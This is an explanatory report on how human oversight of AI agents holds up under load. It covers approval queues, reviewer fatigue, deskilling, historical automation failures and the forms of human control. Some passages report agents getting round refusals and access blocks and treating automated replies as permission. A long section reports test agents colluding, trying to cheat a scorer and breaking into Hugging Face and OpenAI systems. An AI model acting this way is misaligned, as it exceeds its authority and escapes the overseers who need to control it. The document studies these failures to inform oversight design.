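| Any such result, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The written policy alone cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four fifths. Whatever led the older model to act without permission was weak enough for an instruction to overcome most of the time. Astra did better than Sol even without the policy, which suggests that it had learned some caution in training. The table counts only bad results, so it leaves out the time users lost to needless questions.

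Two other tests measured what a model does after something blocks it. OpenAI built both after it finished training Astra, so Astra could not have trained on them. In the first, another AI system had just refused to let the agent run a command. Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, and Astra in none. In the second, the agent met a warning or an "access denied" message in an office task, usually with little at stake. Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs, and Astra in 19%. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI also took some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, an academic security benchmark, and planted a target outside the assigned task. Sol attacked it in 55.4% of runs, and Astra in none.

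OpenAI says that Astra fills in routine gaps by itself and asks questions "when the answer could change the outcome". This is close to the rule in the off-switch game, where a question has value only if the answer might change what the agent does. However, OpenAI is describing its own product. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol, so some of its caution may have been a response to being tested. The problems with GPT-6.1 Astra also suggest that a new version can be worse in this respect than the one before it.

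Asking for permission is of little use if no person answers. In AISI's simulations, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked before an attack. Astra attacked more often, but according to the system card it tried to ask in 81% of cases, and in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. The automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

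## What happens to human review when there is too much to review

Even if every agent asks and a person always answers, there may be too many questions. Suppose the electricity operator now has a thousand agents, each asks for approval four times an hour, and a proper check takes three minutes. The number of reviewers it needs is:

reviewers = agents × requests per hour × minutes per request / 60

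Reviewing these requests would take 200 people doing nothing else, or one for every five agents. Agents also work nights and weekends, so keeping 200 reviewers on duty around the clock would take about 840 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays. If only 50 are on duty, each gets 80 requests an hour, which leaves 45 seconds per request.

More capable agents could increase or decrease the time people spend on review. They may ask questions less often, but each question may cover a longer piece of work that takes longer to check.

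### Why delay grows before the limit

Requests can back up even when their average rate is just under the limit, because they do not arrive evenly. In the simplest model of a queue, requests reach a single reviewer at random, and review times vary randomly around an average of three minutes, so the reviewer can handle 20 requests an hour. The average time from a request's arrival to the end of its review is then 1 / (20 − arrivals per hour) hours.

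| Requests per hour | Share of the reviewer's time in use | Average time to an answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 19.5 | 97.5% | 2 hours |

Going from 18 requests an hour to 19 adds three minutes of work and doubles the average delay. The reviewer can't save her idle minutes for later. If nothing arrives for ten minutes and then six requests arrive together, five have to wait. A manager who sees her idle for a tenth of the day may think she has room for more work, even though people are already waiting half an hour for an answer.

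Fifty reviewers who share a single queue do much better, because someone is usually free. If each is busy 90% of the time, the same model gives an average wait of only about 13 seconds before a review starts. The model assumes that requests arrive independently, but a storm that damages forty lines will make many agents ask at once. Sharing a queue also doesn't fix a shortage of reviewers. The agents make 4,000 requests an hour, and fifty people can properly check only 1,000.

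### Four responses to overload

The company can let the requests pile up. If the agents get on with other work while they wait, the backlog grows by 3,000 an hour, and after an eight-hour shift it would take all fifty reviewers another 24 hours to clear. If each agent stops until it has an answer, the queue stabilises, because a waiting agent sends no new requests. But the reviewers can answer only one request per agent per hour, so each agent works for 15 minutes and waits for 45, and the company gets the work of 250 agents from the thousand it is running.

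Reviewers can check a sample, giving a quarter of the requests the full three minutes and letting the rest through. If one request in a thousand would do serious harm, four such requests arrive each hour, and even perfect reviewers would stop only one of them on average. Checking the riskiest requests would work better, provided someone can identify them without reading every request.

The company can check every request less thoroughly, spending 45 seconds on each. This beats random sampling if a 45-second look catches more than a quarter of the harmful requests. It might catch that many when the harm comes from a typing error in a voltage setting. If a reviewer can find the harm only by tracing the current through three neighbouring lines, a quick look may catch nothing, and the company would do better to check fewer requests properly.

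Or the reviewers can approve everything, which takes almost no time and catches nothing.

A backlog is obvious to everyone, and an accurate log of sampling would show 3,000 unchecked requests an hour. Hurried review and blanket approval would both leave a record of 4,000 approvals an hour, each with a reviewer's name on it, just as careful review would. A company that has promised its regulator human approval of every action has a reason to drift towards these two responses, because they hide the shortage.

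### Why the records can look sound

In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use the term "oversight saturation" for when agents produce more than their human overseers can examine. They warn that it can set in unnoticed long before any particular failure gets past the overseers.

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving many requests in a row. It can affect even a reviewer who has plenty of time, if the last sixty requests were all fine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong, and it can affect a reviewer's first request of the day, before fatigue sets in. Hiring more reviewers would relieve saturation and perhaps some of the fatigue, but new reviewers may trust the machine as much as current ones do.

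Saturation, fatigue and automation bias can all produce reassuring records. A saturated team's log may contain every required approval. As reviewers tire, their approval rate rises, which looks as though the agents are improving. With automation bias, the reviewer keeps adopting the agent's judgement, and an auditor may mistake their agreement for two independent judgements.

The approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers are still reading the requests. If an agent is wrong once in a thousand requests, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them, and a reviewer who has stopped reading approves 100%. To tell the two apart, someone has to plant known errors among the requests and count how many the reviewers catch.

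### How developers answer permission requests

Some of the best data on how people supervise agents come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that repeated approvals lead people to stop paying close attention to what they approve. The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites an earlier company figure of 93% of requests approved. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* puts the figure at 97% by August 2026 and announces that an automatic check would replace routine approval on most of the company's plans. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so 97% may be close to the right approval rate.

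The software blog Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which people and an automatic classifier judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The people blocked 143 (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed level.

The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue. But the testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even when they were fresh, and fatigue can't explain that. They may have trusted the agent too much, found the commands hard to judge from a line of code, or been less careful than they would be with their own files. The figures are secondhand and support a change that Anthropic wanted to make to its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

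Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work, and infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. That probably explains part of the rejection rate, but plans are also easier to disagree with than single commands, since a user may reject a safe plan because she wants the work done differently.

Users supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of a study Anthropic published in February 2026, newer users let the agent run without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with at least 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The interruption rate also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* takes this to mean that experienced users let the agent proceed and step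 in when something looks unusual.

In the terms used earlier, these users have moved from being in the loop to being on it. The rise in interruptions is encouraging because it suggests that many of them are still watching, but it doesn't show that they catch more of the mistakes. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad one, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users may also give the agent harder work that goes wrong more often.

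### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed code change, which colleagues usually review before someone merges it into the product.

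The average active developer at one company went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. He et al. attribute only part of this rise to AI, roughly a 1.5-fold gain in their main estimate, because some of it followed a company-wide trend. By the end of the period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as at the start but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

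The company avoided a backlog, but the share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share in which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Because the total number of pull requests tripled, these percentages don't show how much the counts changed. The table gives the counts, scaled to a starting total of 100 pull requests.

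| | Start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The median size of a pull request also grew, from 35 lines to 61. Together with the doubled load, this suggests that each reviewer faced about three and a half times as many lines, though medians are a rough guide to a total.

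A good change may need no comment, so approving one silently isn't proof of carelessness. He and colleagues also found some signs that reviewers were still taking care. They compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size. Those labelled as AI-authored received about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging. They were also no less likely to be reviewed by a human. Review seems to have declined across the whole company, rather than for AI-written code in particular.

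### What flat revert rates can show

The usual signs of more bad code getting through did not appear, even though there were fewer careful reviews. Developers merged 85% of pull requests at the end, compared with 91% before, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, declined slightly.

The merge rate is weak evidence of code quality because reviewers who become more lenient can keep it steady or raise it while the code gets worse. The revert rate is better evidence because a revert happens after the change has been combined with the rest of the software. If AI-written code had been breaking the product every week, developers would presumably have reverted much more of it.

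But a revert also requires somebody to notice the problem. Suppose a company merges 1,000 changes a month, 2% of them are defective, and its developers find and revert half of the defective ones. That makes ten reverts, or 1%. Later it merges 3,100 changes, 4% are defective, and the busier developers find only a quarter. They revert 31, which is still 1%. The number of undiscovered defects has gone from 10 a month to 93. (These numbers are invented, and nothing in the study shows that this happened.)

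Developers can also repair a defect with a new change rather than undo the old one. The study estimated that bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues can't tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old bugs or new ones. They found that developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the week or two after merging AI-authored code, but this check was coarse because it couldn't link a fix to the lines it repaired. None of these measures would detect code that works today but is hard to maintain in three years.

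A more favourable possibility is that the human reviews that disappeared had been catching few serious defects, or that automated reviewers caught those defects instead. Flat revert rates fit this explanation just as well. They are fairly strong evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but they don't show whether the missing reviews mattered.

The company is also a favorable test case. It embraced AI and put no limit on spending, and mistakes in software are unusually easy to reverse, since a developer can often undo a bad change within minutes. The electricity operator could also reverse a switch setting, but by then the hospital would have lost power.

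### The irony of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers of factory and aircraft systems automate a job because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The operator gets little practice in ordinary conditions, yet has to handle the unusual cases that the machine could not. As the automation improves, failures become rarer and the operator is less prepared for them. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person cannot stay attentive to a screen on which almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour.

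Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Good oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the job, and they argue that extended use of AI wears down all three. The overseer is often also the user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans, tool choices and long records of its reasoning faster than she can read them, so she takes shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

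Companies use people's approvals to train and evaluate AI systems. If tired reviewers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will favour such output, which makes careful review even less likely. This feedback loop is still a hypothesis, but it could arise without any developer intending it.

One objection they consider is that people will adapt, as happened with search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for someone to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that someone has to authorise while a longer plan is under way. A second objection is that better explanations and logs would solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that a tired person may not read an explanation and that a wrong explanation can mislead. They also consider the objection that better-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary, and answer that nobody has yet demonstrated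 such systems.

The argument combines a short-term decline in attention with a long-term decline in skill, and the two may behave quite differently. A reviewer who is inattentive after fifty requests may be fine the next morning, but an engineer who has not planned a switching sequence for five years has lost skill that rest won't restore. The evidence for the short-term decline is fairly good. For the long-term decline, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on early studies and self-reports.

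*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 interviews with specialists in security, intelligence and AI safety. It concludes that people review an agent's work less critically as the agent proves useful, and that operators lose track of what it has done and gradually hand over decisions they never meant to give up. This is informed opinion, without a measurement of how common the pattern is.

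### Measured loss of skill

Measurements are available from medicine. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the doctor works. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found only one study that directly tested whether doctors who have worked with the AI perform worse without it.

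Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) before and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after, a fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

That is a large drop for three months, and missed adenomas matter to patients. But the procedures were not assigned at random, so the drop may partly reflect differences in the later patients, the season, or some other change at the centres.

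A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the procedures in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
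|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the rise among less experienced doctors while they had AI was statistically significant. Six of the 13 doctors did worse in the last phase than in the first, five did better and two did the same.

The trials measured unassisted skill under different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unassisted procedures, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. If so, a company might restore its engineers' skills with regular periods of unassisted work, but it could not count on those skills if the system failed while the engineers were using it daily.

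The Norwegian trial could also have missed a modest loss. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few procedures in the final phase; one did only 14. They had also gained over a year of practice since the first phase, which could have hidden a decline. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate for adenomas was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so a small loss would fit both studies.

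The doctors in both studies still held the camera and examined the bowel themselves. An engineer who only approves an agent's plans gets much less practice, so her skills could fade faster. Neither study looked at people supervising agents, so neither shows how much faster.

### Twenty seconds per target

The best-known allegation of hurried approval concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. His six sources, all unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. They also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

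The army denied this account. It said it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that its information systems are only tools for analysts. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

If the officers' account is right, a lack of staff is not an obvious explanation. Spending twenty minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 12,300 hours, roughly a year of full-time work for six people. Trained analysts may have been scarce in wartime, but the officers also said that their superiors kept demanding more targets and that they had come to trust the system after a sample was checked.

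What a reviewer checks matters even more than how long the check takes. An officer who only confirms that a target is a man can catch the system's mistake if it has marked a woman, but not if it has marked a man who isn't a militant, even if the officer spends an hour on the check.

The army and the officers contradict each other about what the software does. Their accounts of human review could both be partly true, since the army was describing its rules and the officers their practice. A list of approvals wouldn't show who was right, because a target approved in 20 seconds and one approved after an independent investigation could have the same entry in the list. Time stamps and an independent re-examination of a sample of the files would help settle the question, but neither appears to be public.

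## Failures that run faster than people can respond

Even a hurried reviewer sees an action before it takes effect. Sometimes, though, a system is already doing harm when people first notice, and the damage then depends on how quickly they can stop it:

damage = harm per minute × (minutes to notice + minutes to understand + minutes to act)

An hour of confusion matters little if a fault costs a company $10 a minute, but could ruin the company at $10 million a minute. This calculation assumes a steady rate of harm, but in the worst failures the rate grows. Financial markets provided early examples because computers traded there at high speed, without human approval of each trade, long before anyone built AI agents.

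### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a US fund company started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The contracts' value followed the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reports that the program set its rate of selling at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

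The rule may have seemed reasonable, because high volume often means there are plenty of buyers. That afternoon, however, many of the buyers were other firms' trading programs, which held contracts for moments and then resold them, often to one another. Their trading raised the volume, which made the first program sell faster. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, describes 14 seconds in which high-speed traders traded over 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

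| New York time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund company's program starts selling |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The contracts lose more than 5% of their value |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses trading in them for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and then recovers |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |
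| After the close | Exchanges agree to cancel the most extreme trades |
| 30 September | The regulators publish their explanation |

Traders could see the price falling on their screens, but nobody could have worked out the cause during the five-second pause. The pause instead gave the balance of orders time to change, as selling pressure eased and buyers came back. The pause probably helped, since the recovery followed so closely, but a single event can't show what the price would have done without it.

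Individual shares fared worse. Many firms' systems had also stopped trading, to give their staff time to assess the risk. This took buyers out of the market while orders to sell kept arriving, and shares in some large companies sold for a cent. More than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below those of a few minutes earlier. A pause that applied to everyone seems to have calmed the futures market, while the firms' separate pauses made it harder to sell shares at a sensible price.

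The fund company sold the contracts in about 20 minutes, whereas it had once taken more than five hours to sell a similar number with people doing part of the work. One official lesson, reprinted by the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), was that high trading volume is not a reliable sign that a market can absorb sales.

Understanding the crash took far longer than responding to it. The official report came almost five months later, and it was incomplete. It did not mention Navinder Sarao, a London trader whom American prosecutors charged in 2015 with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash.

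### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost about $460 million because of a mistake in a software update. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician had copied new code to only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still held a program Knight had stopped using years before, and a setting in the new orders switched it back on.

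From about 8 a.m., Knight's system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error. But nobody had designed these messages as alarms, and staff didn't generally read them when they came in. The market opened at 9:30, and the old program started sending orders without recording that it had already filled them. City A.M.'s *Knight Capital fined $12m over trading mistake* (2013) reports that the program was trying to fill just 212 customer orders. In 45 minutes Knight sent millions of unintended orders and traded more than 397 million shares.

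Staff noticed that something was wrong but couldn't find the cause. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working properly. This activated the old program on those servers too and increased the losses. Quimbee's case summary, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, adds that the firm's risk-monitoring tool could not automatically stop orders that exceeded Knight's own financial limits.

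The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If it had built up evenly, disconnecting the servers after five minutes would have limited it to about $51 million. Disconnecting a server takes little time, so Knight's staff must have spent most of the 45 minutes noticing the fault and trying to understand it. They presumably hoped to repair the system without shutting down the broker in the middle of a trading day.

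### How one failure causes others

Knight's loss came from one faulty system, but in a cascading failure, each failure can cause others. Whether the cascade dies out depends on R, the average number of further failures that each one causes. If R is 0.5, one initial failure leads to about two in total, or 1 / (1 − R), however fast they happen. If R is 2, each round has about twice as many failures as the last, so the time between rounds determines how many happen before people can respond.

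Suppose a line on the fictional electricity operator's network disconnects, its current shifts to other lines, and every failed line overloads two more. If each round of failures takes five minutes, three lines have failed by the end of an engineer's five-minute check. If each round takes one minute, 63 have failed.

Tight coupling can raise R. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term for systems with so little slack that trouble in one part quickly reaches the next. Power lines that are already full, for example, cannot take on current from a neighbouring line. Similarity between agents can also raise R. If forty agents are copies of one model, they may all respond to an overloaded line by sending current along the same spare line. That choice would be sensible for one agent, but together they overload the spare line. Feedback can have the same effect, as in the flash crash, when heavy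 trading caused more selling, which caused heavier trading.

The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began slowly enough for people to intervene. At 2:14 p.m. the alarm software failed in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, and its operators didn't notice. At 3:05 the company's high-voltage lines began to sag into trees and disconnect. Neighbouring operators phoned to report trouble, but FirstEnergy's staff did not grasp how serious it was.

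A US–Canadian task force later concluded that cutting off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before about 4:06 could have prevented the wider blackout. Nobody did, and relays then disconnected lines and power stations across eight states and Ontario. By 4:13 about 50 million people had lost power. Human delay made the damage much worse during the first hour. Once the fast cascade began, people had almost no time to decide anything, and the relays that protected each piece of equipment helped spread the failure.

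### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had given them security exercises from ExploitGym and had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure their full ability. Some of the exercises may have been impossible, since no model has solved 198 of the 898. The agents were supposed to work alone, but many began leaving one another messages and looking for ways to cheat the automatic scorer.

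Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI for METR, and their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* is the best independent account. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack, mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

| Date (UTC) | What the agents did | What people knew or did |
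|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet during training | An OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission |
| 26–27 June | Took control of an internal software store | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overloaded the store until it failed | OpenAI investigated, took the store offline and rebuilt it |
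| 7–10 July | Reached the internet again, set up a new message board and found Hugging Face logins | OpenAI had restarted its security tests |
| 11 July | Extracted the first confidential data at 04:38 and ran their own commands by 16:07 | OpenAI did not know |
| 12 July | Gained high-level access to several groups of machines | OpenAI did not know |
| 13 July | Took private source code | Hugging Face shut them out |
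| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |

Once the agents could run commands on one Hugging Face machine, they gained high-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. They ran code on 41 production machines, took credentials and some private data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with the company's public models and datasets.

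OpenAI took nine days from the first confirmed leak to link its agents to the attack. Three days before it made that link, it had contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to check whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The attack spread quickly among the agents partly because they were so alike. About 95% of those involved were copies of a single internal model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. On the morning of 11 July, about a fifth of the agents on the message board were taking part. After one agent confirmed that it could extract files, the share rose above 90% within hours. The agents also shared a mistaken belief that the scorer would check the record of their work for cheating, but OpenAI had not set this up. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have received full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out.

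OpenAI's staff did not end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the eleven most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably killed them, but could not establish why. Activity had already dropped considerably when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents the next day.

The agents acted far more slowly than a trading program does. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 02:28 on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, an average of one every 22 seconds. But the agents worked in parallel and kept going through the weekend. One person reading their 70,000 messages and files at 30 seconds each would need 73 eight-hour days. Hugging Face used AI to analyse the attack, and says this took hours rather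 than the usual days. Wijk and colleagues also relied heavily on AI, which made errors that they sometimes didn't catch for a while.

The human delays that mattered most came before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others. Stopping the June test might not have prevented the attack, because the July agents came from new tests and found a different way out. Understanding that agents were cooperating would probably have helped more. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders responsible for incident response had not seen the significance of this in early July, and that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

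Delay also did harm on 19 July, when five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first step to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys, and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. The agents were moving faster than the people investigating them, whereas in the Hugging Face case OpenAI had had weeks to respond.

### The American outages of November 2026

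Between 12 and 17 November 2026 a string of technical failures hit the United States. The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, ‘code orange’ issued* counts seven major outages in six days, including these:

| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 November | Microsoft email and office services | A problem during an earlier network upgrade |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications | Network equipment flooded with data |
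| 16 November | Some JPMorgan Chase banking services | A software bug |
| 16 November | United Airlines' systems for flight crews | None given |
| 17 November | The National Security Agency's internal network | Security patches, according to the director of national intelligence |
| 17 November | Apple services, including iCloud | An internal update |

The failure in air traffic communications led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to stop flights nationwide for about four and a half hours. The FAA could do this before it understood the fault because a plane on the ground is safe. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* describes a cascade in which routine maintenance set off a surge of network traffic that overwhelmed older routers. Investigators traced the surge to equipment in Arkansas and Texas. Four days later they had recreated the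 conditions but had not settled on a root cause, and the maker of a newly installed router said its device appeared to have worked properly.

The NSA outage has the best-supported connection to AI. In October, researchers using AI found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. On 21 October the FBI, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency told organisations to patch vulnerable systems urgently or take them offline. On 17 November the NSA's classified network failed. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not restarted as expected after patching. Several sources gave CBS News the same explanation, and by the next day two of them said the network was running again. The NSA mentioned only "scheduled routine maintenance".

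According to Clayton, AI found the flaw and people installed the patch that caused the outage. The urgency may have left less time for testing, although nobody has published evidence of how the NSA tested the patch. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) quotes Senator Mark Warner's broader claim that AI now finds flaws so quickly that organisations have to patch many old systems at once. That is plausible, but the NSA outage is the only one of these that anyone has explicitly and publicly tied to AI. Microsoft said its own outage had nothing to do with AI.

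Markwayne Mullin, the homeland security secretary, made a stronger claim. Richman and Worcester report that he repeated the view of a technology expert he did not name that AI had caused the separate outages by rewriting code faster than older systems could handle. This is conjecture, because Mullin identified no AI system that had done this and none of the causes the companies and agencies have given matches it.

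Officials also denied that the failures had a common cause. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, called them completely unrelated. Clayton told Congress on 18 November that there was no indication of a link, according to Information Age's *NSA outage raises questions over global IT failures*. But Senator Josh Hawley said that if it was a coincidence, it was the greatest in history. A Reuters story in Cyprus Mail mentions a newspaper report that fixes for AI-discovered flaws had overwhelmed several systems, but Reuters could not verify it. The FAA has not finished its investigation, so a partial connection remains possible.

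### The false alarm of 1983

Acting quickly would have been dangerous on 26 September 1983. Shortly after midnight, the Soviet warning system that Stanislav Petrov was monitoring from a bunker near Moscow reported the launch of one American nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. A missile from the American mainland would take about half an hour to arrive, and his superiors would need most of that time to decide how to respond.

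Petrov noticed the alarm at once but couldn't tell what had caused it. He doubted that the United States would start a war with only five missiles, and he knew the system was new. Within minutes he reported a false alarm, although he later said he had not been certain. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles somewhat later, showed nothing. Investigators concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of missile launches.

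No one can know what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack. He could not launch anything, and his superiors might also have waited for the radar. If the missiles had been real, his report of a false alarm would have used up some of the few minutes his superiors had to respond. His hesitation was valuable because the radar would soon provide an independent check and nothing irreversible would happen before then. Knight, by contrast, lost millions of dollars for every minute its staff spent looking for an explanation.

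A program that passed the satellite warning straight to a launch system would have removed the chance to check it against the radar. A shorter flight would have done the same: a missile from a submarine near the Soviet coast could have arrived in about ten minutes, and Petrov's superiors might have had to decide before the radar could show whether missiles were coming.

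## How much control people would keep

Stanislav Petrov controlled one report on one night. Other people had decided years earlier to build the warning system and to have an officer review its warnings before they reached the generals. An AI system could take over a decision like Petrov's while people kept control of the earlier ones, so "losing control" can mean losing quite different kinds of decisions.

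In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. People also have to be able to change their goals. If the fictional electricity operator's agents kept the lights on all year, but its board could not make them put hospitals ahead of factories, the board would have good service but not control. Chin and colleagues add that control exists at several levels and people can lose it without any AI system gaining it. For example, agents that flooded the engineers with requests would weaken the engineers' control even if the agents had no use for it.

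### Five kinds of control

The operator's staff could decide each switching action themselves, veto actions the agents propose, set rules for the agents, choose or replace them, or shut them down.

| Kind of control | Time needed | Knowledge needed | Alternative needed | At machine speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding each case | Minutes per action | What this action will do | Another workable action | Lost |
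| Vetoing | Minutes, before the action takes effect | How to recognise a bad action | A safe result if nothing happens | Lost, unless the system has to wait |
| Setting the rules | Days to months, in advance | Which situations may arise | Other rules that engineers can test | Survives |
| Choosing or replacing the system | Months to years | How the systems compare | Another system, or trained staff | Survives if the alternative is real |
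| Shutting it down | Seconds to act, longer to decide | That something is badly wrong | Another way to run essential services | Survives, but only stops later actions |

Suppose the agents carry out a switching action within a second of spotting a problem, which leaves no time for an engineer's five-minute check. A veto is less work than checking every action, because she can ignore the harmless ones, but she still has to find the harmful one before it takes effect. A compulsory delay would give her time, but the agents would no longer work at machine speed. She also needs a safe alternative, because if a line is overheating and the agents have proposed only one way to relieve it, vetoing that action may let the line burn.

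Rules avoid the timing problem because people set them in advance, as engineers already do with the limits on relays. People could decide that no agent may cut off a hospital or load a line beyond 90% of its limit, and simple software could enforce both rules. Choosing a system is slower still, and the board might take a year to compare suppliers, however fast the agents act. But if every supplier's product depended on the same AI model, the board would have little real choice.

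Engineers can shut the agents down in a second, without knowing the cause of a fault. But if the agents make ten switching actions a second and the engineers take five minutes to decide, the agents will have made 3,000 by then. After the shutdown, somebody has to run the network without them.

### Counting who can decide

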